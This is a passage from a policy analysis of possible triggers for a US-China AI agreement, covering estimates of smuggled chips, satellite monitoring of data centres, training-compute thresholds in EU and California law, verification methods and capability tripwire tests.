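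Epoch combines the two, giving more weight to diversion, and estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. If the low end is right, investigators already know about most of the smuggling, while at the high end smuggled chips provide more computing power than all the other AI chips in the country combined.

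Every smuggled chip has to be both diverted and sold, so the estimates of chips diverted and chips sold should agree, and they roughly do. But the two estimates share several cases, and much of their evidence comes from the same few newspapers. If journalists have overlooked one large channel, both estimates are too low. Epoch notes that its way of averaging them narrows the range. That would be justified if their errors were unrelated, but they may not be, so the combined range is probably too narrow.

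Earlier estimates overlap with Epoch's. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It draws on reports by six news outlets and on 132 online listings, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. ChinaTalk added 312,000 H100e for 2025 to the CNAS estimate, for a total of 452,000. Epoch's total is almost 50% higher, mainly because Epoch assumes that smugglers carried more of the newest chips. The two totals differ by less than a quarter in number of chips.

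The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch modelled the resale market on the CNAS method. They are also sensitive to news. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 was 240,000 until the Supermicro case became public, and then rose by 30%. An estimate could therefore cross a trigger because of a filing in an American court, even in a month when no chips moved.

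Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If those chips gave as much computing per watt as the ones in the largest American data centre, according to Epoch AI's published figures for that site, they would amount to about 1.8 million H100e, which is above the top of Epoch's range. The two estimates may not contradict each other, because older chips would bring the number down and *No Red Flags* was written almost a year after Epoch's count stops.

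### Records that do not match

Customs data depend on what the shipper declares. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that servers bound for another Asian country arrived in Malaysia under a false description. Analysts can catch some false declarations by comparing two records of the same goods.

Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' trade records. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100e. Trade statistics also differ for innocent reasons, for example when goods pass through a third port and the two customs services record different origins or destinations.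 The gap is consistent with smuggling, but the comparison can support little more than that, and a government could easily dispute it.

Megaspeed is a similar case involving a single company. According to press reports collected in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but has not said how many it found there. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. The US Commerce Department added the company to its list of restricted companies in November 2026.

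The dispute has lasted a year, although the chips are in friendly countries and their manufacturer went to look for them. A similar dispute between rival governments, with no auditor both accept, could last much longer. The current dispute also affects the national estimate, since the 50,000 missing chips make up about two-fifths of the computing power in Epoch's list of allegations.

Some cross-checks are harder to dispute because they rest on physical limits. Grunewald points out that the servers a Bangkok firm reportedly received in the Supermicro case would need more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, while Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. Serial numbers help as well. The Star's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Gigabyte matched servers that had reportedly turned up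 in Shanghai to shipments it had made to a Malaysian customer. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers have found traces of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models. Such traces can show that a type of chip is in use, but not how many there are.

Much of the evidence exists only because somebody in China published it. The nonprofit C4ADS (2026) traced chips partly through Chinese government records, and the larger figure in the Malaysian comparison comes from Chinese customs. A state might stop releasing its statistics if they led to new obligations for it. In SALT II the superpowers promised not to interfere with each other's satellites, and the parties to an AI agreement could similarly promise to keep publishing agreed trade data.

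### What satellites show

Epoch AI also estimates computing power from above. Its staff find sites through news reports and images, then study photographs, building permits and company statements, according to its *Methodology*. The chips are hidden inside the buildings, so analysts start with the cooling equipment outside. They measure its fans and work out how much heat it can remove. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves as heat, so this gives the electrical power of the whole site. They divide by about 1.3, the usual ratio in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, to get the electrical power of the computing equipment, then multiply by the computing power per watt of the chips they believe are inside.

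The cooling estimate alone can be off by a factor of two, depending on fan speed, according to TechSpot. Epoch calculated that xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis had a capacity of between 200 and 500 megawatts, and the published figure was 300.

The last step may cause more trouble between rivals. Epoch lists Colossus 2, the largest American site, at 1.475 million H100e on 1,246 megawatts of computing equipment, or about 1,180 H100e per megawatt. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e on 170 megawatts, or about 480 per megawatt, because Huawei's chips are less efficient. An analyst who applied the American ratio to Horinger would overstate its computing power about two and a half times. American seismologists made a similar mistake when they applied constants from Nevada to Soviet explosions, and the remedy in both cases is to know more about the rival's site. Epoch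 relies on company statements and press reports for the type of chip at Horinger.

Satellites are much better at following construction. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that workers began clearing land at the site in October 2023. The first building was running by June 2025, which analysts could tell partly from the coloured smears that moving fan blades leave in satellite images. Two more followed by August 2026, and Epoch expects another to start in early 2028.

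Images can also show when an owner exaggerates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements by Khazna, a company in the United Arab Emirates, with photographs of its site at Ajman. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre when its permits covered 15. Residents complained, xAI removed turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12. This is about the closest that public evidence comes to showing outside observation change a data centre owner's behaviour.

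The Federation's study also notes that images are poorly suited to finding unknown data centres and reveal little about what happens inside a completed building. Smaller data centres in ordinary buildings may have no recognisable features. Wasil and colleagues suggest using infrared images, which pick up heat, to find hidden sites, but they accept that a state could disguise a site or spread its chips over many small ones. Epoch's database covers 99 sites, most of them American, so the public knows most about the country that already publishes the most. Intelligence agencies surely see more, but a government may be unwilling to show a rival its best images.

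### A trigger at three million

Suppose the two governments had agreed that stricter obligations begin when China's stock passes 3 million H100e. ChinaTalk's estimate is 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A lognormal distribution, in which errors multiply instead of adding, fits such a lopsided range fairly well. Its spread is

σ = ln(4.8 / 1.8) / (2 × 1.645) ≈ 0.30

and the trigger lies ln(3 / 2.8) / 0.30 ≈ 0.23 standard deviations above the central estimate. The chance that China has already crossed it is therefore about 41%. Washington could say that a crossing is almost as likely as not, Beijing could answer that it probably has not happened, and both would be using the same study.

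To be 95% sure that the stock exceeds 3 million, an outsider with the same spread would need a central estimate of 4.9 million. If the stock doubled every nine months, the rate Epoch finds for the world's new AI computing capacity, it would take more than six months to grow from 3 million to 4.9 million. Halving the spread would cut the delay to about three months. Neither delay includes time spent arguing over the estimate.

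The United States would have met the same trigger long ago. Its three largest sites alone hold 3.3 million H100e, according to Epoch. Negotiators would need a measure that works for both countries, such as growth since the agreement began, and China would probably resist any formula that takes the American lead as its starting point.

### Whose chips count

The biggest source of dispute may be how to define a country's chips. In Malaysia, Chinese companies use chips owned by American or Singaporean companies. A treaty could count those chips towards the total for Malaysia, the owner's country or the user's country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts 75% of the computing power of AI supercomputers in the United States and 15% in China, but notes that a machine's location does not determine who uses it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which relies on customs and production records since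 2022, gives shares of 72% and about 10%.

Rented chips abroad are the largest item in ChinaTalk's count. Excluding them lowers the estimate of China's stock from 2.8 to 1.8 million H100e, and the chance that it exceeds 3 million from 41% to about 5%, assuming the same relative spread. Washington can also change this item by law. In November 2026 the Commerce Department closed the loophole that let Chinese developers rent American chips in overseas data centres. If the rule works, a count that includes rented chips will fall even though no chips have moved.

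There is a dispute over which unit to use for counting Chinese-made chips. The H100e measures arithmetic speed, which suits training, but answering users' questions also requires fast memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with slow arithmetic and ample memory. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e, though ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at serving users.

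Beijing uses yet another unit, the EFLOPS, which is a billion billion operations a second. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives the official figure for June 2025 as 788 EFLOPS. That figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, so it equals about 800,000 H100e. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a government speech that gives 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025. That would be 1.6 million H100e if the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, but 800,000 if it is for 8-bit, at which an H100 is twice as fast. The two governments could settle such questions quickly before signing an agreement, but doing so would be much harder after one had accused the other.

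Chips in storage are a third problem, because a count of sales includes them and a count from satellite images doesn't. ChinaTalk's total also includes chips that have since burnt out. Leaving out stored chips would be risky because they could be put to use quickly. Epoch allows only about three months to fit servers into a finished building at Horinger. Counting stored chips, however, would require inspections inside warehouses.

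### The gap between the two countries

The parties might prefer a trigger that depends on the ratio between their chip stocks, such as one that fires when the lagging state comes close enough to race. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, gives scenarios for this ratio. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms, including what they rent.

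If Washington takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese firms rent chips through large American cloud companies, the American lead peaks at 7 times in 2027. By 2030 it falls to 5 times, or to 3 if China also expands its chip production. If Washington instead enforces its controls strictly and withdraws licences to export Nvidia's H200, the lead doubles from 6 to 12 times in 2027. It then reaches 17 times by 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly, but falls to 5 times if production grows fast. Rhodium thinks a muddled course between the two is most likely.

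For 2030 the scenarios therefore range from 3 to 17 times, and much of the difference comes from American policy. A ratio trigger would let one party delay or hasten the stricter obligations by changing its export rules. It would also combine the errors of two counts, and the two sides would have to agree on whose count includes a rented American chip.

### How early the count moves

Construction gives the longest warning. The Federation of American Scientists puts the usual time from concept to commissioning at 18 to 30 months. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that it takes between just over a year and about 3.6 years to get from the start of construction to operation. At Horinger, 20 months passed between the first clearing of land and the first building running.

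An observer can't use all of that time, because a cleared field does not show what will be built on it. Workers cleared three zones at Horinger at once, but only two later received the cooling equipment that points to AI. Once that equipment is visible, the remaining warning time may be a few months or more than a year. One building was structurally complete in February 2025 and running by June. Another lacked only some cooling towers that February but did not start running until about May 2026.

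Sales and smuggling records reveal chip movements months after they happen. Epoch published its smuggling study four months after the period it covers, and the comparison of Malaysian and Chinese trade data took more than eight. Gigabyte traced its servers about a year after shipping them. With a lead time of nine months, as in the earlier example, most of the warning time would be gone before states began arguing about the numbers. Satellites also give little or no notice when new chips go into an existing building.

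### Counting with the rival's help

Inspectors could remove much of the uncertainty, but only at the sites they know about. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving AI chips unique identifiers, which inspectors would compare with a data centre's declared inventory, much as nuclear inspectors check numbered seals. Their precedent is New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, which allowed each side 18 inspections a year to count specific weapons. Gigabyte's search shows that at least one manufacturer can already match a server to a buyer. Checking identifiers also reveals less about a company's secrets than examining what its chips compute, so by Coe and Vaynman's reasoning it should be easier to accept.

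Location tracking would cover chips wherever they are. CNAS proposes software that a chip's owner could use to prove that the chip is not in China. In one common design, a trusted server sends the chip a request that only that chip can respond to correctly, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. If a chip doesn't reply, the system cannot determine whether it is broken, in storage or somewhere it should not be.

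Wasil and colleagues regard such features as a long-term goal, partly because so many chips without them are already in use. This problem should shrink quickly. If the world's stock of chips multiplies by 2.5 each year, today's chips will make up 40% of it in a year and 16% in two. Trust is a bigger obstacle. CNAS designed its proposal to enforce American export controls, but a joint trigger would need the same feature in Huawei's chips, and each government would have to believe that the other's software had no other function.

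Until then, the parties might do better to monitor single sites instead of national totals. They could set a trigger at, say, 500 megawatts of visible cooling capacity in one place. The treaty would then limit something that can be observed by satellite, as the counting rules in SALT II did, and the parties would not have to agree on how to convert cooling capacity into chips. They would still have to define a site. Epoch treats buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, but calls this a rule of thumb, and a state could build just beyond whatever distance the treaty named. Cooling for 500 megawatts would also serve about 385 megawatts of computing equipment, or about 455,000 H100e at the efficiency of Colossus 2 but only about 183,000 at that of Horinger, so China would reach the trigger with less than half the computing power. Beijing might accept that in return for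 not having to declare its chips, as Moscow accepted an overcount of its launchers in 1979.

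## Training compute as a trigger

Training compute is a more direct indicator of danger than chips or buildings because it measures training that has taken place, rather than a country's capacity to train. Lawmakers in the European Union and California already attach obligations to it.

### Two ways to calculate it

In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) gives developers two formulas. One starts from the model:

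C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6PD, where C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model trains on. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters is trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

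This formula assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token, and many models don't. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. An analyst who put the larger figure into the formula would overstate the compute by a factor of about 18.

The other formula starts from the hardware:

C = N × H × U × L

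Training compute is N × H × U × L, where N is the number of chips, H the peak speed of each chip, U the share of that speed achieved in practice, and L the length of the run in seconds. An H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic has a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A run on 100,000 such chips at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, would use about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Developers can read these figures from their own records, and the Commission expects their estimates to be accurate to within 30%. A rival has to estimate each factor from outside. Say it knows the number of chips and the length of the run to within a factor of 1.5, and the utilisation to within a factor of 1.33 (between 30% and 53%). If the three errors are independent, the combined error is a factor of

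exp √(ln² 1.5 + ln² 1.33 + ln² 1.5) ≈ 1.9

in either direction, which gives a range of 1.6 to 5.9 × 10²⁶. If all three errors point the same way, the factor is 3. The number format can add another factor of two, because an H100 does twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic and the Commission counts every operation equally. By changing format, a developer could double its official total while the building looked the same from outside.

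### The case for compute

Training compute works well as a trigger because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. The developer must reserve chips and electricity for weeks or months, so it can work out the rough total in advance. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models* reports that the European Commission, in its guidelines, expects developers to make this estimate before pre-training starts. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the main threshold. If two rival states honestly gave each other such notices, neither would lose time detecting that the other was going to cross the threshold.

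Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued that compute was the most suitable measure for identifying models that regulators should examine. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, still call it the best available proxy. They point out that compute roughly tracks capability, that outsiders can in principle check it, and that it rises with cost, so the duties fall on the richest developers. It also helps that compute depends on physical chips, because a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*.

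The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty based on this reasoning. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* accepts that limits on capabilities would in principle be better than limits on training compute. But people learn what a model can do only after training it, and by then they may be unable to contain it.

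*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also prohibit more than 16 H100s or their equivalent in one place outside monitored facilities. MIRI chose such low thresholds because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and the strongest existing models might already be close to dangerous.

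Compute thresholds are hard to police. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost only about a million dollars, and MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not monitor clusters of 16 chips reliably, but it points out that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach the 10²⁴ limit. That figure assumes each chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second, and at 40% of that speed they would need five years. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips would be much easier to notice, but MIRI chose the lower limit because it put caution ahead of visibility.

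Developers passed 10²⁴ FLOP long ago, so an escalation trigger at that level would fire on the day the agreement was signed. A trigger meant to fire later has to be set above the largest existing training runs, and by MIRI's reasoning any threshold in that range is a gamble.

### Thresholds in current law

Legislators have set widely different compute thresholds. The last column of the table below shows how long the 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier example would take to reach each one.

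| Rule | Training compute (FLOP) | What begins there | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²² | Approval and monitoring | 4 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 10²³ | Documentation and copyright duties | 42 minutes |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²⁴ | Prohibition | 7 hours |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumed "systemic risk": model tests, incident reports, security | 3 days |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency and safety duties for frontier developers | 29 days |

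The EU's thresholds are presumptions. The developer of a model above 10²⁵ can argue that it is less capable than expected for that much compute, and the Commission can place a model below 10²⁵ in the same class if it is capable enough. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). JD Supra's *California SB 53* explains that the law's compute total includes initial training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or material modification. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows that New York's RAISE bill then had the same compute threshold as SB 53. RAISE also covered smaller models derived from large ones, but only if the developer had spent at least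 $100 million on compute.

Compute thresholds have proved difficult to update even when no rival state has to agree. The EU's AI Act tells the European Commission to adjust its threshold as technology changes, and the Commission can do so without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany pressed it to raise the threshold to spare local companies. By April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a change, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers SB 53 covers. The state's technology department will instead send legislators recommendations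 every year.

### What a rival can see

Satellite images can show a data centre being built, but not whether the chips inside are training a model or answering customers' questions. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states have no reliable way to learn the details of computation in a rival's data centres. Spying and hacking may reveal important facts, but are unlikely to give steady access to everything the machines do.

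Outsiders can estimate an upper limit on training compute with the SALT-style rule suggested earlier, which counts every site as if it spent all its time on one training run. At the same 40% utilisation, Huawei's site at Horinger, with 81,000 H100e, could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 36 days, and xAI's Colossus 2 could do it in about two. Both countries would therefore cross a trigger set at California's level of 10²⁶ FLOP within weeks, whatever their companies were training. Negotiators could set the number much higher, but the trigger would still be based on chip counts, with an extra step to convert them into FLOP.

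The upper limit also fails if a developer links several sites. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread a training run over many data centres with little loss of efficiency. A state would then have to watch small sites as well as large ones.

### Checking a training run with the rival's help

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification that states could use to check each other's training. The three hardware layers are features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also covers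 inspections and limits on the connections between chips.

| Method | Access the rival must give | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations of planned runs | A written notice | Yes, in EU law, though it starts from the developer's word |
| Whistleblowers, interviews | Safe contact with staff | Yes, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | None | Yes, but hard to show to others |
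| Inspections in person | Entry to data centres | Inspectors could start almost at once |
| Logs, partly re-run | Logs, plus code and data inside a cluster both sides trust | Not ready |
| Network taps, power sensors | Devices installed in data centres | Some parts exist, but the analysis is unsolved |
| Limits on connections | Physical access, but no code | Needs small changes to existing equipment |
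| Chip-based attestation | Suitable chips, and trust in their maker | Partly, but not secure against states |

Declarations require the fewest resources of any method. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a version in which the developer notifies a government or an international body, and the company that rents out the chips checks for this notice before providing them. This works less well when the developer owns its data centre, or when the rental company answers to the government that wants to hide the run.

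Inspectors can use logs to check whether declarations are true. The data centre records what each chip does and periodically hands over a cryptographic commitment, a short string calculated from the code, data and model in use. The string doesn't reveal the code, data or model, but it won't match if the data centre later presents different ones. Inspectors pick segments of the log at random, and a cluster that both sides trust repeats the calculations. Inspectors then add up the chip-hours that the log explains and check whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for an undeclared training run.

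The sampling is fairly easy. If 5% of the segments are false, re-running 60 at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment. Accounting for the remainder is harder. At the speed assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. The 100,000-chip cluster has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, so its owner would have to explain more than two-thirds of them to rule out such a run. If ten clusters of that size could pool their unexplained hours, their owners would have to explain about 97%. Baker and colleagues list further problems, including code and data that a cheat designs to pass the re-run.

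In chip-based attestation, a chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement about the software it is running. Some recent chips can already do this while hiding the data from other parties, using a feature called confidential computing. But anyone who extracts the key can forge the statements, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that the feature would withstand every attack a state could mount. As with location tracking, each government would also have to trust the other's chips, and Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

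They put more hope in separate devices, such as network taps, which the two states could make together on older production lines. With focused effort, they write, engineers might design and install such devices in as little as several months. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test a secure processor to sit beside each AI chip in less than two years. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that experts' views on hardware-based verification between states range from thinking it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to thinking it is impossible. Because these views differ so widely, a treaty should not depend on any one of these devices arriving on time.

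Limits on connections between chips make large training runs impractical. During training, chips must exchange corrections to the model, which can be billions of numbers at each step, while a chip serving customers sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing fast connections within groups of, for example, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. Chips could then serve customers almost as before. The method is less suited to newer kinds of training because, as Erben and colleagues note, much of the computation resembles ordinary use of the model.

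Staff could start reporting violations before verification hardware is ready. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to start, but the programmes' success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Harack and colleagues would not rely on staff alone to verify an agreement. Their caution seems right for the United States and China, because a government can threaten its own citizens and dismiss a defector's story as a lie.

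Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't verify rules about computation in data centres today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the near term, because inspectors with generous access can often make up for missing technology. MIRI's *Summary*, a March 2026 account of their study, still lists secure chips and trusted clusters as research topics.

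An escalation trigger also has a timing problem, because states would postpone obligations such as inspectors in data centres and devices on networks until the trigger fires. Until then, they would have only declarations, informants and their own intelligence to judge whether it should fire. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty had the same defect, since the data needed to judge compliance were due only after ratification. Unless the parties accepted some inspection of computing from the start, the trigger would depend largely on each side's honesty.

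### More capability from the same compute

Even if the parties could measure training compute perfectly, it would become a less reliable guide to capability each year as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, an equally capable model would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years. MIRI has since written that more recent data suggest a much faster trend, but gave no figure.

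Gains in efficiency shorten the warning time. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months for a decade. If the danger begins at eight times the trigger, as in the first example of this kind, growth in compute alone leaves 18 months of warning. If efficiency also triples each year, effective compute doubles every 3.3 months and the warning falls to 10 months. With a tenfold yearly gain, it falls to about 7.

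Average rates of progress also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, on its own cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, or almost two years of ordinary progress. The next such invention could arrive without notice, and counting chips or operations would not reveal it.

A compute threshold can miss a strong model such as DeepSeek-R1. MIRI calls the model close to the frontier but estimates its training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than half the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 4% of California's. The California Legislature (2025) acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal critique of compute thresholds, argues that more efficient training could make the thresholds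 less relevant to regulators' goals.

Developers also make models more capable after pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. California and the EU both count the operations used in this training, but each one may add more or less capability than an operation used in pre-training. Erben and colleagues write that, among the makers of reasoning models trained this way, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about how it trained them or divided its compute. Outsiders therefore have little basis for estimating how much pre-training compute a given amount of reinforcement learning is equivalent to. To address this, MIRI proposes a separate, lower limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, which would also apply to models that existed before the agreement.

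These totals also leave out the compute a model uses when it answers a question. Daley noted that this compute can add abilities without a new training run, so a developer can improve a finished model by buying more chips to run it. Erben and colleagues conclude that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. A trigger based on training compute would still detect a race to build ever larger models, but would probably miss a dangerous advance made by other means.

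### Lowering the number or limiting research

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the parties can lower the number as efficiency improves. If efficiency triples each year, a trigger of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year to track the same capability. A treaty could include such a schedule from the start, so the parties would not have to renegotiate the number every year. But the schedule would soon make the trigger harder to observe. A training run that needs 100,000 chips now would need only 16 after eight years, or after less than four years if efficiency rises tenfold each year. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter, and argue that states should not monitor those even if they could.

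Politicians may also want to raise the threshold rather than lower it. Erben and colleagues recommend using a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because tracking a fixed level of capability becomes harder as efficiency improves. Such a threshold has to rise as more developers pass it, which is what France and Germany wanted. An escalation trigger warns of a particular danger, so it has to fall as efficiency improves. Governments that copied a domestic threshold into a treaty would be using a number designed for a different purpose.

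Scher and colleagues propose stopping the drift by restricting research into better algorithms. Monitored training runs could use only methods on an approved list, and any new method would be evidence of forbidden research. They think enforcement is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and states could watch for violations through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They say they are not enthusiastic about restricting research but consider it necessary.

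The logic holds for a treaty that aims to halt AI development. It suits an escalation trigger less well, because a ban on research would be a heavier burden than most of the duties the trigger is supposed to start. The ban would also depend on watching people, and Scher and colleagues themselves expect that AI capable of doing AI research could speed up the discovery of efficient algorithms. Until states are ready for such a ban, they could keep the duties at a compute trigger modest, for example an exchange of test results. A false alarm would then do little harm, but the trigger would still miss some of the systems it is meant to detect.

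### Definitions the parties would fight over

Any agreement would have to define what counts as a single training run. Developers pause runs, change the data and resume, or return to an old model months later with new training. The EU's guidelines treat later development of a pre-trained model by the same company as part of the same model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). A different company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. Under a treaty that copied this rule with a trigger at 10²⁶ FLOP, one company could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a second could add 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A state that controls both companies could easily arrange this, and the model's training would total almost 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP without either company reaching the trigger.

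The parties would also have to agree on which operations count. The Commission says a complete list is not feasible and gives examples instead. A developer that generates training data with a model must count the compute used for data it later discards. It may leave out compute used to generate publicly available data, so it could lower its total by publishing the data. It may also leave out failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose abilities it transfers to a smaller one. The parent model would normally cross the trigger itself, but it might predate the agreement or belong to a country that has not joined.

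Even the margin of error could start a dispute, because the Commission's 30% allowance would let a developer honestly report 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a run whose true total was 1.04 × 10²⁶. Secret models are a larger problem. The EU's obligations fall on companies that place a model on the market, while California's also cover a developer that has only begun training. Rival states would need wording closer to California's, since the model that worries them most may be one that a laboratory or an army never releases.

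Inside the EU, the Commission rules on a developer's objections and the Court of Justice can give the final interpretation of the law. The United States and China share no such authority, so they would have to settle as much as possible in advance. The annex to the Commission's guidelines shows the calculation for eight models. Before signing, the two governments could each do the same for American and Chinese models whose developers agreed to open their records, then compare the totals. If the totals differed by more than the agreed margin, negotiators would know which definitions to rewrite.

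## Capability evaluation results as triggers

A capability evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities directly, whereas chip counts and training compute measure the resources used to build it. A trigger based on such an evaluation could catch a dangerous model that was trained with little compute, and it would not fire for a model that used a lot of compute but can do no serious harm.

### Tripwires

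AI companies already apply capability triggers to themselves. By the end of 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a policy that ties stronger safeguards to named abilities. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls such an ability a tripwire and proposes six: two on chemical and biological weapons, two on cyber attacks, one on persuasion and one on AI research. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, chose abilities that might emerge fairly soon, could do damage worth tens of billions of dollars or more, and would need safeguards that take a long time to prepare.

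One of Karnofsky's tripwires is a model that can advise a college-educated person with no relevant expertise as well as a human expert could, giving that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Nobody could test this directly, so he suggests an approximation in which non-experts attempt similarly difficult laboratory tasks with harmless materials. Some of them get the model's help, and a control group gets only search engines and textbooks. The model fails the safety test if the people it helps succeed fairly often, and more often than the control group.

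Karnofsky calls this a "limit eval", meaning the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. A model that helps people in the laboratory might still not help a real attacker, but no practical test could settle that, so he would act as if the model had the dangerous ability. This rule suits a treaty because the parties would only have to agree on the test result, not on how dangerous the model is. Cheaper tests can rule out weaker models, since a model that can't answer written questions about pathogens is very unlikely to guide a novice through laboratory work. A model that can answer them may still be far from able to do so.

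Even a limit eval can produce an unclear result. In a hypothetical trial, 12 of 40 people succeed with the model's help and 6 of 40 without it. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 9, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −3 to +33 points. One government could say that the model doubled the success rate, and the other could say that it may have had no effect. With 160 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to 6 to 24 points, but the testers would have to recruit and supervise 320 people.

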